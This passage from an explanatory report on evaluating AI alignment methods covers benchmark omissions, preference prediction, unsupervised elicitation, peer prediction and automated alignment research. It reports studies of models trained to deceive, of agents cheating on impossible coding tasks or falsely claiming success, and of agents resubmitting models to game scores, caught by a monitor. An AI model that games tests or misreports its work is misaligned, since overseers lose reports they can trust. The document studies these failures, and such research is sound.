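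score of A = 90 × (1 − f) + 40 × f

score of B = 85 × (1 − f) + 60 × f

A gains 5 points on every checkable request and B gains 20 on every open-ended one. If f is the share of open-ended requests, B leads when 20f is greater than 5(1 − f), or f is above 20%. In OpenAI's InstructGPT data that share is 57%, so B would lead by about 71 to 62. A would still be the better choice for an accountant who only wants sums checked.

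Leaving out a category can change a ranking even when all the tasks have correct answers. The LiveBench score is the average of its six categories. In late 2024, Step-2, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, averaged 55.1, slightly ahead of the August version of GPT-4o at 53.8. Step-2 led because of the instruction-following category, where it scored 79.9 and GPT-4o scored 68.6. Without that category, GPT-4o would have been narrowly ahead, by 50.8 to 50.1. White and colleagues found that instruction-following scores correlated relatively weakly with scores in all the other categories, so the other five would have been poor predictors of the missing one.

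### What is a point worth?

The assumption that the two kinds of points are worth the same has no justification beyond simplicity. If a point of win rate is worth k points of accuracy, B leads when

f > 1 / (1 + 4k)

| Value of a point of win rate, in points of accuracy | B leads when open-ended requests exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% of use |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

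The threshold also depends on how we measure B's advantage. B's win rate is 20 points higher than A's, but only 10 points above the 50% it would get if the methods were equally good. Counting its lead as 10 points has the same effect as setting k to 0.5, and raises the threshold from a fifth of use to a third.

No experiment can determine the right value of k, because accuracy and win rate measure different things. Accuracy is how often the output is right, while a win rate is how often people prefer one output to another, no matter by how much. B could win 60% of comparisons because its speeches are slightly more fluent, or because a few of A's speeches are so cold that no one could read them aloud. Unlike accuracy, a win rate also depends on what the output is compared against.

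The developer could ask users how many wrong sums they would accept in return for a better speech. This would provide evidence about what those users value. But the daughter and the accountant would give different answers, and the developer would still have to decide whose answer counts. Letting people use both methods for a month and choose one would have the same problem. It would also miss some of A's advantage, because many users wouldn't notice that B had given them wrong answers.

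The exchange rate doesn't matter when one model is better on both kinds of task. If A were more accurate and people also preferred its speeches, A would rank first for any positive k and any mix of requests. An evaluator needs some evidence from the open-ended tasks to know whether this is the case.

### Can correct answers predict preferences?

Leaving out open-ended tasks would do little harm if accuracy on the other tasks predicted which systems people prefer. LiveBench provides some evidence that it does, since its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena scores. But that comparison, like the one for AlignEval, covers models of very different general ability.

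In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared several thousand models from a public leaderboard, using the models' answers to about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each pair, they checked whether the model with the higher average accuracy was also the preferred one.

They then tried to improve the prediction by giving each question its own weight. Suppose model X answers only a logic question correctly, model Y answers only a chemistry question correctly, and X is the preferred model. With equal weights, the two models tie. Training raises the weight of the logic question and lowers that of the chemistry question, so X scores higher. The penalty for each pair has the same form as the one for reward models.

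Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. These are the percentages of pairs they ordered correctly among models with at least about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

| Preference, and the reward model that supplied it | Plain average | Best single task | Weighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 54.2 | 67.5 | 77.8 |
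| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 55.9 | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| Honesty, DPA | 56.7 | 67.9 | 74.6 |

The plain average, which most leaderboards report, was hardly better than chance, with a rank correlation with the preferences of at most 0.20. Weighting the questions raised the correlation to about 0.7 in three of the four cases and to 0.33 in the fourth. So the answers to factual questions contained information about which models were preferred, but weighting them equally hid most of it.

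An important limitation of these results is that the preferences came from reward models, not people. The models were ranked by the scores that reward models gave their responses to IFEval, the instruction-following test. The low figures therefore show that average accuracy is a poor predictor of certain reward models' scores, and the tests on creative writing showed that a reward model can be a poor guide to people's taste. The results also depended heavily on the choice of reward model. For helpfulness, the weighted questions ordered 78% of pairs correctly when checked against one reward model and 62% when checked against another.

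The method also needs a lot of data. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions because they didn't know in advance which data would be most useful. Some groups of about 20 models worked nearly as well as the full set, but the researchers identified them by testing many groups. They couldn't pick a good group beforehand from the models' family and generation. Reducing the number of questions was easier, since 1,500 questions chosen by an existing method worked as well as all 5,000.

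Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a reliable preference ranking to learn from, and that someone who already has one may not need a new benchmark. The method could still save work for a developer who has preference rankings of small models and wants to predict those of large ones. But the weighted score can no longer be read simply as accuracy, and the formula allows negative weights, which would make a model lose points for correct answers. Models trained to raise such a score might learn to answer the heavily weighted logic questions without becoming more helpful.

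The low correlation here is compatible with LiveBench's 0.91, because accuracy can separate a strong model from a weak one and still reveal little about which of two strong models writes better. Leaving out open-ended tasks is therefore riskiest in studies of preference-based alignment, which often compare versions of the same model. Feuer and colleagues found that in such comparisons the win rate can rise while knowledge falls. Testing only on questions with known answers can also make methods for supervising work that nobody can check look better than they are.

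### Reporting an omission

A reader can allow for an omission only if the evaluator says which tasks are missing and why. The reason determines how the gap could be filled. If the evaluator left out proofs because a program couldn't match them to a stored answer, an expert could grade them. If a prayer was left out because raters disagreed about it, a larger panel would show how opinions split. If the evaluator ran out of money, someone else could test the missing tasks.

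The report should also estimate what share of the intended use the missing tasks make up. White and colleagues say what kind of request LiveBench can't score and why, but they don't estimate how common such requests are. They call the average of the six categories a model's overall performance, which in effect gives travel guides a weight of zero. Even a rough estimate would be useful. In the example of methods A and B, knowing whether open-ended requests make up 5% or 50% of use would help a great deal.

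Any other evidence on the missing tasks should appear next to the accuracy table, along with its uncertainty. If B's 60% came from only 100 comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over 50% to 70%. With equal exchange rates, the share of open-ended requests at which B overtakes A would lie between 11% and 86%, a range too wide to be of much use.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a dataset of 317 million preference judgements on 2.8 million texts, from 42 tasks in seven creative domains. It argues that earlier datasets mostly cover a single creative field or focus on correctness, chat or safety. It also counts mathematics and coding as creative, because people decide which code to merge and which work deserves a prize. A program can pass every test and still be so hard to read that no one wants to maintain it, so an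 accuracy table may miss problems like this even for the tasks it includes.

The conclusion of an evaluation should cover only the tasks that were scored. Accuracy on sums and trivia, for example, can't show that a method aligns models better in general. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar argument about testing a model rather than the product built on it. In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first response, while the other has the model ask about the patient's medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A score for the model alone can't show how either clinic's system will behave.

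The evaluator could report that method A answered 90% of the scored tasks correctly and method B 85%. The evaluator would then explain that the test left out eulogies and other personal writing, about a third of expected use, because there is no correct text to compare them with. The evaluator would add that people who compared drafts without knowing which method had produced them preferred B's in 60% of 400 comparisons. The developer could then choose between the methods, and the daughter would have good reason to choose B.

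## How can methods be tested when nobody can check the answers?

People can at least say which of two funeral speeches they prefer, but on some tasks their preferences are little help because they can't tell a good output from a bad one. Few people could judge a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and a panel of physicists in 1880 would have given the wrong answer about light. Researchers have therefore developed methods that train or score a model without labels from people. To test such a method, they usually take a task with known answers, run the method without using those answers, and then score the results against them.

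Suppose the task is to sort 1,000 solutions to problems like the baker's into right and wrong ones. The researcher gives the method the solutions but not the labels. If the method sorts 900 correctly, the researcher has some reason to trust it on problems that nobody has solved. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the unsolved problems are to the solved ones, which this test can't measure.

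### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method called internal coherence maximisation in this way. It starts from a language model that has only learned to predict text. Such a model has probably picked up concepts like mathematical correctness already, so a set of correct labels should form a pattern that it recognises. The method searches for labels with a high score on

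score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. If 20 solutions are labelled according to whether they are correct, the model can predict the label of the 21st, but it can't if the labels are random. Labels would also be easy to predict if every solution were called correct. To prevent this, the second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling both 25 and 35 as right answers to the baker's problem. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

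A computer can't try every set of labels, because 1,000 solutions can be labeled in 2^1,000 ways. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a solution, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set. The researchers then train the model on the labels the search found.

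Wen and colleagues compared this with training the same Llama models on labels from the dataset. These are the percentages of test items that each version got right:

| Task | Labels found by the method | Labels from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 |
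| Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the hidden labels. They ran the method again on a file without any labels, and a coauthor reproduced the findings with separate code. On the blog posts, the method did far better than people, who were right about 60% of the time.

The last row, unlike the other three, measures agreement with human preferences. There is no factual answer to which response is more helpful, so the 68.0% is how often predictions matched the majority vote of four raters. The competing model was trained on labels from one rater each, which are noisier. The method's lead of 2.5 points is also only about 23 of the 933 test pairs. So the result suggests that the method can predict popular preferences about as well as a model trained on single raters' choices,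 but not that it is better than careful people at identifying the more helpful response.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's general concept of a good poem. The daughter's wishes for her father's speech may be just as particular. If so, someone would have to ask her about them, because a method that only draws out what a model has already learned can't reveal them.

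### An assistant without an answer key

Wen and colleagues then used a variant of the method to train a general assistant from Claude Sonnet 4. They collected 5,000 pairs of responses and used the method to label which response in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. They used each reward model to train a separate assistant by reinforcement learning.

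This time there were no hidden labels to check against. A third reward model, from the production version of Claude Opus 4, scored both assistants' responses to the prompts in RewardBench. The two did equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and code, where people can check the answers. They may be right, but the scoring model could also explain the pattern. If it shares biases with the model that produced the labels, it would favour the first assistant most on chat, where there is no correct answer to limit their effect. The same concern applies to the reward model Gold, which judged stories by models from its own family. The bias could equally favour the second assistant, if the scoring model had learned from the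 same human labels. Having readers compare the assistants' answers without knowing which was which could help settle this.

### Questions that have no answer

Hidden-label tests may be too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual test sets differ from real tasks in three ways. In these test sets, truth is normally the most obvious pattern, about half the items are true, and every item has a definite answer.

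To test the first of these, Canavan and colleagues took mathematics problems with two proposed solutions and added a sentence in which a professor endorses one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra exclamation marks made much less difference, probably because a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation is. When given statements by politicians and others, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. A researcher without the labels might have thought the methods had separated true claims from false ones.

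The balance of correct and incorrect solutions in the training set also mattered, though less predictably. Two methods that look for a pattern in the model's internal activity did much worse when the set contained only correct solutions, but as well as usual or better when it contained only incorrect ones.

The third difference matters most for tasks without a ground truth. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with normative political claims, such as ones about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Each method gave every item a truth score. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and the political claims in between to indicate uncertainty.

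They measured the two halves of this separately. For the mathematics they used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For the contrast with politics they defined relative confidence, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from within the mathematics items. If M stands for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones, then

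relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / [½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of P)²]

Suppose a method gives every correct solution +4 and every incorrect one −4, with equal numbers of each. Its AUROC is then 1, whatever it does with the political claims, but its relative confidence varies a great deal:

| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +2, half −2 | 80% |
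| Half +4, half −4 | 50% |
| All +8 | 33% |

Some of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested had an AUROC above 0.8, but none that worked without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a relative confidence below 60% means that the political scores are spread more than four fifths as widely as the mathematics scores. Such a method gives nearly as confident scores on gun rights as on arithmetic, but it would still do well on an ordinary hidden-label test, which would contain only the arithmetic.

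The model's internal activity contained the information needed to tell the difference. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read that activity, using correct labels, and a halfway value for political claims, and it did well. But the training required someone to say in advance which items had no answer.

One limitation of this result, which Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the mixture is artificial. Solutions to word problems look so unlike political claims that some methods just separated the two datasets, as in the last row of the table. Low relative confidence can therefore reflect a difference in subject matter as well as misplaced certainty about individual claims. A more realistic test could mix two kinds of claim about the voting age, such as whether 16-year-olds would turn out to vote and whether they should be allowed to. Another limitation is that Canavan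 and colleagues didn't test internal coherence maximisation itself. The procedure that sorted the mathematics well and was overconfident about politics was a substitute that takes less compute. It relabels the data several times, and earlier work had found that its labels were similarly accurate.

### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction takes a different approach to missing answers. It scores raters by comparing them with each other, and it comes from research on how to pay people whose work nobody can check. Paying them simply for agreeing would reward anyone who calls every item good. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway, which they estimate from the raters' reports on other items. In its simplest form,

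score = (agreement on the same item) − (agreement across different items)

Suppose two raters don't read the speeches and each says "good" at random 90% of the time. They agree on the same speech with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. One rater's verdict on one speech matches the other's verdict on a different speech with the same probability, so their score is 0.82 − 0.82 = 0.

Now suppose that half of the items really are good and each rater independently rates 80% of the items correctly. They agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their ratings of two different items match half the time. Their score is therefore 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, which can be calculated from their ratings without knowing which items are good.

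However, the rule rewards anything that raters notice in common. If two raters call a speech good whenever it is long, and half of the speeches are long, they always agree when rating the same speech and agree half the time when rating different speeches. Their score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, far higher than the careful raters' score. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) gives the example of graders who check an assignment's grammar instead of whether it is correct. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) analyses the extreme case, in which a signal that takes little effort to observe is identical for all raters and unrelated to quality.

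Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that the raters' payoff is highest when all of them make an effort and report honestly. Their model assumes that a rater who makes no effort can only guess, so the example of the long speeches doesn't contradict this result. The model also assumes that each item has a true quality that nobody can observe.

That second assumption fails for the prayer at the funeral. Suppose half of the drafts contain a prayer, 60% of mourners approve of all the drafts with a prayer and none of the others, and the remaining 40% do the reverse. Each mourner is scored against another chosen at random. If everyone answers honestly, those in the majority score 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 on average, and those in the minority score 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. The daughter, who thinks a prayer would be hypocritical, could therefore raise her score by pretending to want one.

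Even raters with the same standards may have a reason to misreport if their opinions come in degrees. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), rules that reward honesty when raters perceive only "high" or "low" generally fail when raters hold graded opinions, because someone near the borderline may do better by reporting the other answer. In an experiment described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), paid online workers playing a simple version of the game soon coordinated on untruthful answers that earned more, while participants without such an incentive often told the truth.

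### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers, which rarely match word for word. Several language models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model earns

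score = log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

If reading the second answer makes the first answer four times as probable to the expert, the score is 1.39. The idea is that an answer from a model that understands the problem can help predict the other models' answers, including their mistakes, while a misleading answer can't.

Qiu and colleagues tried this on about 37,000 questions with known answers, which they used only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. The expert was about 60 times smaller than this model. Training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters, much larger than the expert, worked less well.

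The scores tracked accuracy best in subjects with definite methods. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.66 across scientific and technical subjects and 0.33 across the others. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. All of these questions had correct answers, so the near-zero correlation in the humanities gives little reason to expect good results on a funeral speech, which has no answer key. If most models write about the father's garden, a speech about the garden would help the expert predict the other speeches, while a speech about the sea wouldn't.

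Shared errors were a problem here as well. With four participating models and an expert of similar size, the method punished deception when one model was deceptive, but rewarded it when two or more were. The method did better with a much smaller expert, favouring honest models when the group was evenly divided and giving mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues think weak experts work better because they rely more on the answers they read. But the choice of expert can reverse the result. In another test, scores from an expert with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, while scores from one with 7 billion had a correlation of −0.16. They advise trying several experts on a few tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. This still requires some labels, and the best expert on those tasks may not be the best on tasks that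 nobody can check.

### Can AI systems take over alignment research?

The difficulty matters a great deal if developers use AI agents for the research meant to keep later AI systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such research could be convincing but wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

Their argument starts from the need to estimate how likely the next model is to pursue a hidden aim. Releasing the model to find out would be unsafe, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge what it implies about behaviour in situations they haven't tested. They then have to combine many such findings into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues regard both steps as fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

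The second step can go wrong even if every study is sound given its assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how language models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is about 10%. The studies' agreement would then not confirm their findings, just as agreement among raters who all favour long speeches would not confirm their ratings.

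Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in AI research. Agents learn errors from training on flawed judgements, they also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and copies of one model are likely to share their errors. Later results might not expose a mistake until after someone has released a dangerous system.

The premise about human judgement has good support from the history of science, but the claim that AI errors will be harder to spot is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. These results show that agents produce misleading work under pressure, but also that people caught it, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

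### The reply from measurable failures

The strongest reply is that much alignment research doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the finished work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults of language models that already have tests, including deception, flattery of the user and invented claims. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train each fault out of a small model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and kept trying for up to two days.

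Each team worked with three to five tests of one fault. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share covered = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 60% to 80% covers half the distance to 100%. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. An agent that covered half the distance on three tests and none on a fourth would therefore score zero, so it couldn't succeed by ignoring a hard test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

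The agents never knew about one further test for each of the ten faults. The team's top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests. The methods also reduced the faults in almost all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke them, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

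For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The people had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

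In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on the simulated conversations. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used those conversations to choose the training data, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a score on a test it had never seen.

These results are good evidence against the view that automated alignment research must wait until someone solves the problem of fuzzy tasks. They are much less informative about the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already done the fuzzy part by deciding which ten faults mattered and which tests captured them. A model judge also scored some of the tests. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to work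 with when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test.

Even for a familiar fault like flattery, which method looks better can depend on the test. In a side experiment where agents had to find unusual methods, their method against flattery scored at least as well as the ordinary one on the tests they could see, but did worse in the simulated conversations. Across the main experiments, better test scores generally went with better behaviour in conversation, but finding this exception still required running the conversations.

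Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test agents on the harder kind of work. In one, people without expertise judge a question with an agent's help and are then graded by an expert who can check the answer. In the other, the agent gets the notes and code of a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, and must continue the work towards a result the researchers already know.

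Both are hidden-label tests, so the objection by Canavan and colleagues applies to them. Projects that finished with a clear result are probably easier to judge than those that never produced one, and using only those projects would not penalize an overconfident agent that always announces a firm conclusion. Researchers could include some projects that ended without an answer and credit the agent for reporting that the evidence is inconclusive.
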